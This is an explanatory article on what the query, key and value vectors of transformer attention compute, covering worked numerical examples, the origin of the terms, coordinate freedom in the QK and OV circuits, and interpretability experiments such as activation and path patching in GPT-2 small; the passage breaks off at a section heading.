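# What the query, key and value components of attention compute in trained transformers

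## What are queries, keys and values, and what do their names suggest?

Most large language models are transformers, which are neural networks that process sequences. Their characteristic operation is attention, which combines information from different places in the sequence. For every item in the sequence, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. The names come from data retrieval, where a system compares a user's query with a set of keys and returns the value stored under the matching key. The designers of attention had this process in mind, but researchers have had to examine the internals of trained networks to find out whether the three vectors behave that way.

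Text enters a language model as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model replaces each token with a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. There are usually 12 to 96 layers or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). Each layer has two parts, attention and a feedforward network. Each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. This accumulating vector is called the residual stream, and every token has its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with layers passing information to one another only by writing to it and reading from it. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's residual stream into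 a probability for every possible next token.

The feedforward network handles each position separately, so only attention carries information between positions. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, any information about the chicken in the vector for "it" got there through attention.

An attention layer splits this work among several heads, units that run in parallel, each with its own weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per attention layer. Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, has vectors of 16,384 numbers and 126 layers with 128 heads each, for a total of about 16,000 heads.

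### What one head computes

Let x_i be the residual stream vector at position i (in practice, a rescaled copy of it). The head multiplies this vector by three weight matrices:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

Training sets the head's three matrices, and the head then applies the same three at every position of every text. In the 2017 model, each matrix reduces a vector of 512 numbers to one of 64, so a head works with only a small part of the information in the residual stream.

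Next the head compares positions. Call i the query position, the one that receives information, and j the key position, the one that supplies it. The attention score is the dot product of the query and the key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products), divided by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in each:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

The division keeps scores from growing too large. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k. With 64 entries, scores would typically be around 8 in size, large enough that almost no training signal would get through the next step. Dividing by √64 brings them back to around 1.

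A model that learns to predict the next token must not see the tokens that follow, because the answer is among them. A causal mask therefore sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i. The softmax function then turns the scores for one query position into weights that sum to one, which together make up the attention pattern:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Since exp(−∞) is zero, later tokens get no weight. The head uses the weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix W_O, converts the average back to the full width of the residual stream:

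r_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j,  o_i = W_O r_i

The model adds o_i to the residual stream at position i. Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation up to r_i for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V. They then join the results of all the heads end to end and multiply by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding up the outputs. Researchers can therefore study each head's contribution separately, with W_Q and W_K determining where the head attends and W_V and W_O determining what it adds to the residual stream.

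### A head worked by hand

An invented example with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors can show every step. The residual stream vectors are x_1 = (1, 1), x_2 = (0, 2) and x_3 = (2, 0). In the attention head, W_Q leaves a vector unchanged, W_K swaps its two entries, and W_V and W_O each flip the sign of the second entry. The query at position 3 is then q_3 = (2, 0), and d_k is 2.

| Position | State x | Key k | Value v | q_3 · k | Divided by √2 | Weight |
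|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 1.414 | 0.187 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | 4 | 2.828 | 0.768 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |

The exponentials of the three scaled scores are 4.113, 16.919 and 1, which sum to 22.032. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the weights in the last column. The weighted average of the values is (0.277, −1.723). W_O flips the sign of the second entry, so the head's output is (0.277, 1.723), and the residual stream at position 3 becomes (2.277, 1.723).

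The query at position 2 is (0, 2). Its dot products with the three keys are 2, 0 and 4, so without a mask most of the weight would go to position 3. The mask excludes position 3, so the softmax divides the weight between position 1 (0.804) and position 2 itself (0.196).

Even this small head differs from the intuitive picture in two ways. First, position 3 attends most to position 2, although their states, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are at right angles. If the head compared states directly, position 3 would attend mostly to itself. Second, the value at position 2 points in the opposite direction to the state it came from, and W_O then reverses it.

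### Position and the key-value cache

Apart from the mask, nothing in this arithmetic depends on word order. Swapping the first two tokens of the example leaves the output at position 3 unchanged. The *Attention* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* calls this order blindness, and because of it designers have to supply position separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding, which put position into the residual stream, where it could affect queries, keys and values.

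A later method, rotary position embedding or RoPE, acts inside the head. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of modern transformers. RoPE takes the entries of each query and key in pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotation leaves the vector's length unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, and position affects the dot product only through the distance between the tokens. Suppose the head above turned its vectors by 30 degrees per position. The query at position 3 and the key at position 2, both (2, 0) before rotation, would end up 30 degrees apart, and their dot product would fall from 4 to 4 cos 30°, about 3.46. The same vectors at positions 103 and 102 would also give 3.46,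 and three positions apart they would give zero. Real heads have many such pairs, which turn by different angles per position. The formula in *Translution* (2025) applies the rotation to queries and keys but not to values.

Queries also differ from keys and values in how long a model needs them. When a model writes text one token at a time, an attention head compares each new token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, then averages their values. The causal mask prevents a new token from altering anything at earlier positions, so those keys and values never change. Software therefore stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them at every step. It can discard each query after one use. In this respect, attention does resemble a database, with a growing store of keys and values and a stream of short-lived queries.

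### Where the names came from

The attention calculation was in use before its parts were called queries, keys and values. Early translation networks compressed a whole source sentence into a single vector and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept a vector for each source word, which they called an "annotation". Before producing each word of the translation, their model scored every annotation against its own current state, passed the scores through a softmax and took the weighted sum of the annotations. They described this as a soft search through the source sentence. On English-to-French translation, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. The paper does not use the terms query,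 key and value, and its model used the same annotations for scoring and for the weighted sum. Later writers applied the terms to this model, as in *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019), which calls the annotations keys and the translator's state the query.

The names came from research on question answering. The original Memory Networks of 2014, as summarised in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), stored items in an array and picked out a couple of supporting items for each input. In *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015), Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues replaced this hard choice with a softmax, so that the whole system could learn from questions and answers alone. The query was a question, such as "Where is the apple?" after a story in which Sam picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops it. The system embedded each sentence of the story twice, with one matrix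 for comparison with the question and another for the output, and embedded the question with a third. Under different names, these were today's key, value and query matrices, though the team often made the question and comparison matrices identical.

*Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) supplied the terms "key" and "value", which accurately described the parts of its system. People chose features for the key that helped match it to the question, and features for the value that helped match it to the answer. For the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key contained the film and the relation "directed by", and the value contained "Ridley Scott". For ordinary text, the key could be a window of several words and the value only the word at its centre. Questions and keys went through the same matrix, so a high score indicated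 shared content. On a test of questions about films, separating keys from values raised accuracy from 78.5% to 93.9% when the system read from a database, and from 69.9% to 76.2% when it read Wikipedia articles.

A few months before the transformer, Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*, applied the idea to next-word prediction. They argued that earlier models overloaded a single vector, which had to predict the next word, serve as a key and store content for later use. They split the vector into separate parts while holding the number of parameters constant. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, fell from 82.0 to 78.2 with two parts and to 75.8 with three. This is evidence for separating the jobs, but it supports the transformer's particular division only loosely, because the third part was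 for prediction and a single part served as both key and query. The model also attended mostly to the last five words, and a simpler network without attention, which joined together its most recent outputs, reached 75.9.

Vaswani and colleagues then used the vocabulary more generally, defining attention as a mapping from "a query and a set of key-value pairs to an output". One use of attention in their translation model still resembled a lookup, since the queries came from the translation in progress and the keys and values from the source sentence. In self-attention, the only kind that most language models now use, all three come from the same residual stream vectors. *Distance-based Self-Attention Network for Natural Language Inference* (2017) credits Vaswani and colleagues with introducing the three concepts. But Jurafsky and Martin trace the terms to memory networks, and the wording Miller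 and colleagues used a year before Vaswani and colleagues' paper supports this.

The names fit the system they came from because people chose what went into its keys, but nobody chooses what goes into a transformer's keys. The weight matrices start as random numbers, and training adjusts them only to give the actual next token a higher probability. No part of that objective rewards a query for expressing a need or a key for describing its token, so if some other use of the three vectors predicts text better, training will favour it.

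### The lookup picture as a set of predictions

Attention is still usually taught as a form of retrieval. Shen (2026), in *Intro to Machine Learning*, a lecture course at MIT, starts from an English-to-French dictionary in which the key "apple" has the value "pomme", and presents attention as a "soft" version of this lookup. If the dictionary has no entry for "orange", an ordinary lookup returns nothing, but a soft one can return a blend of the entries for similar fruits. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the query as representing the information that a position seeks, the key as what a position offers, and the value as "the actual information to be aggregated". Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, bases a theory of machine reasoning on the retrieval reading, in which keys stand for roles such as subject or object and values stand for whatever fills them.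 Dhayalkar concedes that real models fit this scheme only approximately, because heads often serve several functions at once and spread their attention widely.

Taken at its word, the picture makes five claims that experiments on trained models can check.

1. The query encodes what to look for. It should then vary with the kind of information that would help at that position, and swapping in a query from another context should redirect attention to a different kind of token. A vector that only identified the current token, or its place in the sentence, would not fit the name.

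2. The key describes its own token's content, as a dictionary headword does. The architecture does not guarantee this. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream often reserves room for information about tokens other than the one at that position, and W_K is free to read any of it.

3. A high score means resemblance. Jurafsky and Martin introduce the dot product in these terms: the larger the score, the more similar the vectors. But a dot product also grows with length. For the query (2, 0), a key of (1, 0) points in exactly the same direction and scores 2 before scaling, while a key of (3, 3) points 45 degrees away and scores 6. A stronger version of the claim, that heads attend to tokens which are themselves alike, already fails in the head worked by hand above, so the open question is how often it holds in trained ones.

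4. The value is the content that the head returns. Heavy attention to a token should then mean that a lot of that token's content moves, and the value vector should show what the content is. Dive into Deep Learning cautions that attention weights reveal where a head reads without revealing what function it computes.

5. The three roles need three projections. If Daniluk and colleagues were right about overloading, a transformer that has to use one matrix for two of the roles should predict text noticeably worse than one with separate matrices for all three.

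## Which parts of queries, keys and values does the model's behaviour fix?

A model's behaviour mostly doesn't determine the query, key and value vectors that a researcher could extract from it, though all five claims assume that it does. Two heads can attend to the same tokens with the same weights and write the same outputs on every possible text, even when their queries, keys and values are very different.

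### Two products per head

With the query and key written out in full, the attention score is

s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d_k

where ᵀ marks the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. The scores depend on the two weight matrices only through their product. The same goes for the other half of the head, where

o_i = Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

Elhage and colleagues built their framework on these two products. The QK circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K, takes two residual stream vectors and gives a score. The OV circuit, W_O W_V, takes one vector and gives what the head would write if it attended only to that vector's position. They acknowledge that most of this algebra was already known, and their contribution was to use it to interpret trained weights.

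In the head worked by hand above, the two sign flips cancel, so the product W_O W_V is the identity matrix and the head copies states unchanged. Its output at position 3 is the weighted average of the three states, and the sign reversal in the value at position 2 has no effect on that output.

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running an attention-only model once to record every head's attention pattern, then running it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. Apart from normalisation, the second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens, and the QK circuits have no further effect on it. The circuits separate cleanly within a head but less so across layers, because an earlier head's output becomes part of the state from which a later head computes its queries and keys. Induction heads, which continue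 repeated sequences, depend on this interaction between layers.

### Changing the vectors without changing the head

Take any invertible matrix M with d_k rows and columns. Replace every query q with Mq, and every key k with M⁻ᵀk, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. Then

(Mq) · (M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ k = q · k

and every score stays as it was. Multiplying M into W_Q and M⁻ᵀ into W_K makes the change permanent. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give this rule along with its counterpart for values, in which Mv replaces v and W_O M⁻¹ replaces W_O.

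Suppose M turns (a, b) into (b, a + b). Its inverse transpose then turns (a, b) into (b − a, a). In the hand-worked head, the query at position 3 changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the keys change as follows.

| Position | Old key | Angle to old query | New key | Angle to new query | q · k, old and new | Weight, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 45° | (0, 1) | 0° | 2 | 0.187 |
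| 2 | (2, 0) | 0° | (−2, 2) | 45° | 4 | 0.768 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 90° | (2, 0) | 90° | 0 | 0.045 |

Position 2 gets four times as much weight as position 1 in both coordinate systems, but which key the query resembles depends on the coordinates. In the old coordinates the query is identical to the key at position 2, so a match between them would seem to explain the attention. In the new ones the query points exactly along the key at position 1. The vector (2, 0) also changes from being the key with the most attention to being the key with the least.

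A query or key is therefore almost impossible to interpret on its own, because its length, its individual entries and its angle to other vectors all depend on M. Elhage and colleagues warn against interpreting the entries, since nothing in the architecture ties them to meaningful properties. It still makes sense to ask what a query encodes, because M is invertible. Any information in q can be recovered from Mq, and two tokens with the same query before the change have the same query after it. It is harder to tell whether a high score means resemblance, because in a head with this much freedom in the choice of M, the angle between query and key is not evidence either way.

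*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that, for almost all weights, two attention layers without RoPE that compute the same function differ only by matrices like M and by the order of their heads. In the 2017 transformer, W_Q and W_K together hold 65,536 numbers per head, and the choice of M, a 64-by-64 matrix, accounts for 4,096 of them.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, argue that training doesn't settle on a natural choice of M either. Changes that don't affect the model's function don't affect its loss, so training has no gradient along them and the coordinates stay near their random starting point. This holds exactly only under idealised training. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), who also trained small models with no W_Q, point out in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*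 that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, acts on the four matrices separately rather than on the two products. It can therefore favour some versions of a head over others.

An experiment by Tran and colleagues suggests that similar heads trained from different random starts do end up in different coordinate systems in practice. They took six-layer text and image models, retrained only the first attention layer from different random starts, and averaged the weights of pairs of the resulting models. Plain averaging raised the loss. Matching corresponding heads before averaging, without aligning the coordinates inside them, left 62% to 91% of that increase, depending on the dataset and the position scheme. Aligning the coordinates as well left 7% to 12% of it.

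Methods that look at one matrix at a time can go wrong because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K has no effect on behaviour, but it halves the gradient for W_Q and doubles the gradient for W_K. Gradients measure how sharply the loss responds to each weight, so a ranking of heads by gradient size may change, according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026). Li and Shen avoid the problem by comparing heads through their QK and OV circuits instead of their raw weights. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) likewise uses only the query–key product to measure a head's capacity to respond to position.

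### What narrows the freedom

The argument so far applies to models that add position to the embeddings, such as GPT-2. With RoPE, M has to cancel at every distance between query and key. The M in the table does not cancel in the earlier example with a turn of 30 degrees per position, where it would change the dot product from 3.46 to 5.46.

Tran and colleagues prove that, under RoPE, the only changes to queries and keys that preserve the model's behaviour are one rotation and one scaling for each pair of entries. The rotation is the same for the query and the key, while the scaling multiplies the query and divides the key by the same factor. A head with 64 entries therefore has 64 free numbers, compared with 4,096 without RoPE. The model's behaviour fixes the angle between query and key within each pair, but not the angle between the whole vectors, because each pair can have its own scaling.

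RoPE does not act on values, so it does not restrict their freedom. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing weights at lower precision, uses this freedom to rotate values into coordinates that are easier to compress. It does not use the query–key freedom because RoPE leaves too little of it to help.

Some models also normalise queries and keys before comparing them. In the form given in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the head divides each vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Rescaling the whole of W_Q then has no effect, but an M that stretched some directions more than others would no longer cancel, because it would change the divisor differently for different tokens. Rotating a pair would mix two entries that usually have different gains. If the gains are held fixed, a model with both RoPE and normalisation allows little more than flipping the signs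 of a pair in the query and key together.

A third restriction applies to the many models that save memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. Any change to the keys has to suit all the heads in the group. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that this reduces the freedom from one transformation per head to one per group. The queries of two heads in a group are therefore in the same coordinates, so researchers can meaningfully check whether they are the same.

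### What bias terms do

Many models add a learned constant vector, called a bias, to each query, key and value. With q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q and k_j = W_K x_j + b_K, the dot product expands to

q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)·b_K + b_Q·(W_K x_j) + b_Q·b_K

Neither term containing b_K depends on j, the position attended to, so each adds the same amount to every score for a given query position. Adding c to all the scores multiplies every exponential by e^c, which cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. The key bias therefore has no effect on the attention weights, as *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) noted. In the hand-worked head, a key bias of (5, 0) would raise the dot products at position 3 from 2, 4 and 0 to 12, 14 and 10 without changing the weights.

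The cancellation also means that only differences between scores for the same query position matter. Elhage and colleagues caution that QK weights aren't comparable between different queries.

The query bias can change the attention weights. Its term b_Q·(W_K x_j) depends on the key but not on the current token, so it adds the same amount to a given key's score for every query. In the hand-worked head, a query bias of (0, 3) would add 3, 0 and 6 to the three dot products, making them 5, 4 and 6, and position 3 would overtake position 2. If a query represents what to attend to from a position, the bias is the part that is the same at every position in every text.

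Because the attention weights sum to one, the weighted average of the values includes the value bias b_V in full. The head therefore adds the constant W_O b_V to the residual stream, whichever positions it attends to.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested this on trained models by replacing biases with random numbers between −5 and 5. A version of the language model RoBERTa-large that classified sentence sentiment with 96.4% accuracy scored exactly the same with random key biases. Random query biases cut its accuracy to 70.1%, and random value biases cut it to 49.1%, about chance. They also trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, and the average loss was 2.9250 without key biases and 2.9251 with them.

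Standing scores can be large. In the smallest GPT-2, tokens in the second half of a passage give the first token an average of 56% of their attention across the middle and later layers. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that setting the query biases to zero reduced this to 25%. The paper notes that models without query biases also attend heavily to the first token, so the bias is only one way of producing the effect.

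With RoPE, the key bias affects attention. The rotation applies to the whole key, including the bias, so the term (W_Q x_i)·b_K varies with distance and no longer cancels. The bias can therefore favour certain distances regardless of which tokens are there. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) analyses this case in Pythia, a family of models with both biases and RoPE.

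### Low rank, and what factoring costs

The QK circuit of a head in the 2017 model is a table of 512 by 512 numbers, but the head computes every score from a query and a key of only 64 numbers each. The table's rank is therefore at most 64, so it responds to at most 64 independent directions of the residual stream on each side. In Llama 3 8B, the example in *Patterns and Messages* (McCormick, 2025), the limit is 128 out of 4,096. Two tokens whose states differ only in directions the head ignores on the key side get identical keys. Which directions a head ignores doesn't depend on M, so the model's behaviour fixes this much of the query and key.

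Trained heads use the full width they have. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, examined 9,512 heads in fourteen models, averaging each QK matrix with its transpose and counting the nonzero eigenvalues (roughly, the independent directions in which the result has any effect). Every head had twice as many nonzero eigenvalues as its query vectors have entries, which is the maximum possible. But O'Desky also proves that almost any pair of query and key matrices of these proportions would reach this maximum, so the count shows little more than that the heads have not collapsed to fewer dimensions. *Multi-Head Attention* found that the heads it examined were not low rank individually, but that the combined query–key product of a whole layer was, which suggests that the heads overlap.

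Factoring the value–output matrix into W_V and W_O saves a lot of computation. By McCormick's count, applying the merged matrix to one token of Llama 3 8B takes about 16 million multiplications and additions, while applying W_V and then W_O takes about 1 million. Factoring also forces each head to select which information to move between positions, because all of it must pass through the head's value vector.

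Elhage and colleagues found a drawback to dividing the head into two circuits when they studied models with one attention layer and no feedforward network. These models are simple enough that their weights can be multiplied out into tables covering the whole vocabulary. The QK table shows how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token. The OV table shows how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

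The largest entries combine into what they call skip-trigrams: an earlier token, then possibly a gap, then the current token and the next one. With "Israel" earlier in the text and "K" as the current token, for instance, the model raises the probability of "nes", on the way to "Knesset". But neither table covers all three tokens. If a is the earlier token, b the current one and c the next, the head can only represent something like

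f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c)

If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", then "in" and "at" must both attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" must raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues saw many such errors in the expanded weights, though they say they picked striking examples, and they didn't measure how much the errors reduced prediction accuracy. They expected other parts of a larger model to partly mask the errors.

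A query can change how much of a value is passed on but not what the value contains, just as a database record stays the same whichever search retrieves it. In this case, that limits what attention can do.

### Other names for the parts

Elhage and colleagues suggest that it can be useful to describe transformers without queries, keys and values, treating these vectors as intermediate results in computing the two products, W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V. McCormick builds on this idea by proposing names for what the products yield when applied to a token's state x_j. The token's "message" is W_O W_V x_j, the content it contributes to any position that attends to it. Its "pattern" is W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, a template that gives a high score when another token's state lines up with it. The term "message" comes from research on graph neural networks. McCormick prefers the image of tokens communicating to the usual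 one of a query extracting what it needs, because the querying position has no part in producing the message.

Messages and patterns are better defined than the vectors they replace. In the hand-worked head, the messages are the three states, and neither the messages nor the patterns change with M. Both do depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. Li and Shen show that these coordinates can also be rotated throughout a suitably normalised model without changing its behaviour, but all the heads share them, so messages and patterns can still be compared between heads. Patterns have one further ambiguity, because adding the same vector to all of them shifts every score for a query equally and so leaves the softmax output unchanged.

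However, the scheme fits poorly with RoPE, which McCormick's example, Llama 3, uses. RoPE puts a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so a token has a different pattern at every distance. RoPE does not affect the messages.

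## How can researchers test what each one contributes?

The algebra shows which properties of a head researchers can determine from its behaviour, but not which of those properties matter when a trained model processes real text. To find that out, researchers need experiments that separate the effects of the query, the key and the value. Looking at attention patterns is much easier, but in 2019 researchers disagreed about how much the patterns reveal.

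### What an attention pattern leaves out

Researchers often display attention weights as a heat map over a text and treat the most heavily weighted words as the reasons for the model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on models that classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Most were recurrent networks, an older design that reads words in order, with a single attention layer on top. They argued that if attention weights explained predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

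Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match a gradient-based measure of importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the output. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient-based measure averaged about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste", but they found other weights that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction.

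The correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that encoded each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlation was lower in recurrent networks because they mix information from the whole text into the vector at each position, so a large weight on a position doesn't necessarily mean a large weight on the word there. The same concern applies to transformers, whose earlier layers add information from other tokens to each token's residual stream.

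Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes all its weights with the same parameters. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the score for sorting hockey posts from baseball posts only from 0.942 to 0.934.

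Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending differently, and often succeeded, but the new weights were less informative. They tested this on film reviews by using attention weights to guide a simple network that saw each word in isolation. The network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful to what the model does or only plausible to a reader. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the dispute and conclude that attention patterns are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening in the model.

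An attention pattern also contains no information about the values. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model told not to use a particular word. When the context strongly favored that word, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 if the model used the word and 0.012 if it didn't. The overall pattern therefore did not distinguish failure from success, though averaging over heads could hide a difference in a few of them.

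### Removing, freezing and patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove a head's output and measure how much worse the model performs. Setting the output to zero can mislead, because later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a constant. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of similar texts and so removes only what varies between them. Either way, ablation removes the effects of the query, key and value together.

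Researchers can isolate the values by freezing the attention pattern, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment. If they then change something earlier in the model, any effect that passes through the head must pass through its values. The head's output is a weighted sum of values with fixed weights, and Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used this in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* to calculate how much each earlier position contributed. But freezing the pattern doesn't explain why the head attends where it does, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found was the central part of the computation for many prompts. For example, researchers might find that the model produced a name because a head attended to that name, without learning why the head attended there.

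Activation patching can test each of the three vectors separately. Researchers run the model on two texts that differ in a chosen way, then rerun it on one of them with a single vector replaced by its counterpart from the other. Patching a query changes one position's attention to everything before it. Patching a key changes how much attention its token gets from every later position. Patching a value doesn't change the head's attention pattern.

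The hand-worked head can illustrate all three. The second text has the same tokens with the last two swapped, so its states are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The table shows how patching one vector at a time into the original run affects position 3.

| Vector patched | Weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 | Head output at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187, 0.768, 0.045 | (0.277, 1.723) |
| Query at position 3 | 0.187, 0.045, 0.768 | (1.723, 0.277) |
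| Key at position 2 | 0.673, 0.164, 0.164 | (1.000, 1.000) |
| Value at position 2 | 0.187, 0.768, 0.045 | (1.813, 0.187) |

The query and value patches have similar effects on the output for different reasons. The query patch makes the head attend to a different position, while the value patch changes the content the head gets from the same position. Researchers who measured only the output could confuse the two.

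Patching also avoids the problem of arbitrary coordinates. The original vector and its replacement come from the same head, so any change of coordinates transforms both in the same way and leaves the result of the patch unchanged.

Patching a query can show that the query matters, but not which earlier head influenced it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to identify that head. The method tests the connection from one head, the sender, to a particular input of a later head, the receiver. The steps for a receiver's query are as follows.

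1. Run the model on both texts and store the output of every head.
2. Rerun the original text with the sender's output from the second text, holding every other head at its original output. The feedforward layers recompute as usual. Record the query that the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original text once more with the recorded query in the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

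Because the other heads stay fixed in step 2, the recorded query reflects only the sender's direct influence, including any that passes through feedforward layers. The change in the model's final output then measures how much that influence matters.

### Tracing a circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification. One way to solve it is to find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that remains.

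The researchers measured success with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before the final softmax. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that for the repeated name. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". For the second text in each patch, they used the same sentence with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition.

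Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Patching the paths from each head to the logits identified three heads that strongly favoured the correct name, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). They called these name-mover heads. From the final "to", the heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To test what each head would write when attending to a name, they multiplied the state at the name's position by the head's OV matrix and converted the result into scores for the vocabulary. The name itself was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

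Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attended more to "Mary" than to "John". They patched only the name movers' queries. They set aside the values because the heads seemed to just copy names, and the keys because "Mary" appears so early in the sentence that its key probably contained little task-specific information. Path patching to the queries identified four earlier heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". In an ordinary run, then, these four heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

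Researchers traced how earlier heads affect the S-inhibition heads through all three inputs. They found no significant direct effect through the queries, some through the keys and the most through the values. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly from the final "to" to the second "John", where earlier heads have already written information about the repetition.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
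|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Attend from "to" to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries |
| Name-mover | 3 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit |
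| Negative name-mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Elhage and colleagues call it composition when an earlier head's output feeds a later head's query, key or value. All three kinds occur here. The S-inhibition heads feed the name movers' queries, the previous-token heads feed the induction heads' keys, and the duplicate-token and induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads' values.

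Wang and colleagues also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. They patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with different names, a different order of names, or both. The numbers in the table are the resulting logit differences. "Reversed" means that the patched output pointed to Mary instead of John, or to her position instead of his.

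| Information about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone made the model prefer "John", while reversing the name only halved its preference for "Mary". Wang and colleagues fitted the results with a sum of two effects, 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name. Most of the information these heads add to the query is therefore about position in the sentence.

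### When other heads compensate

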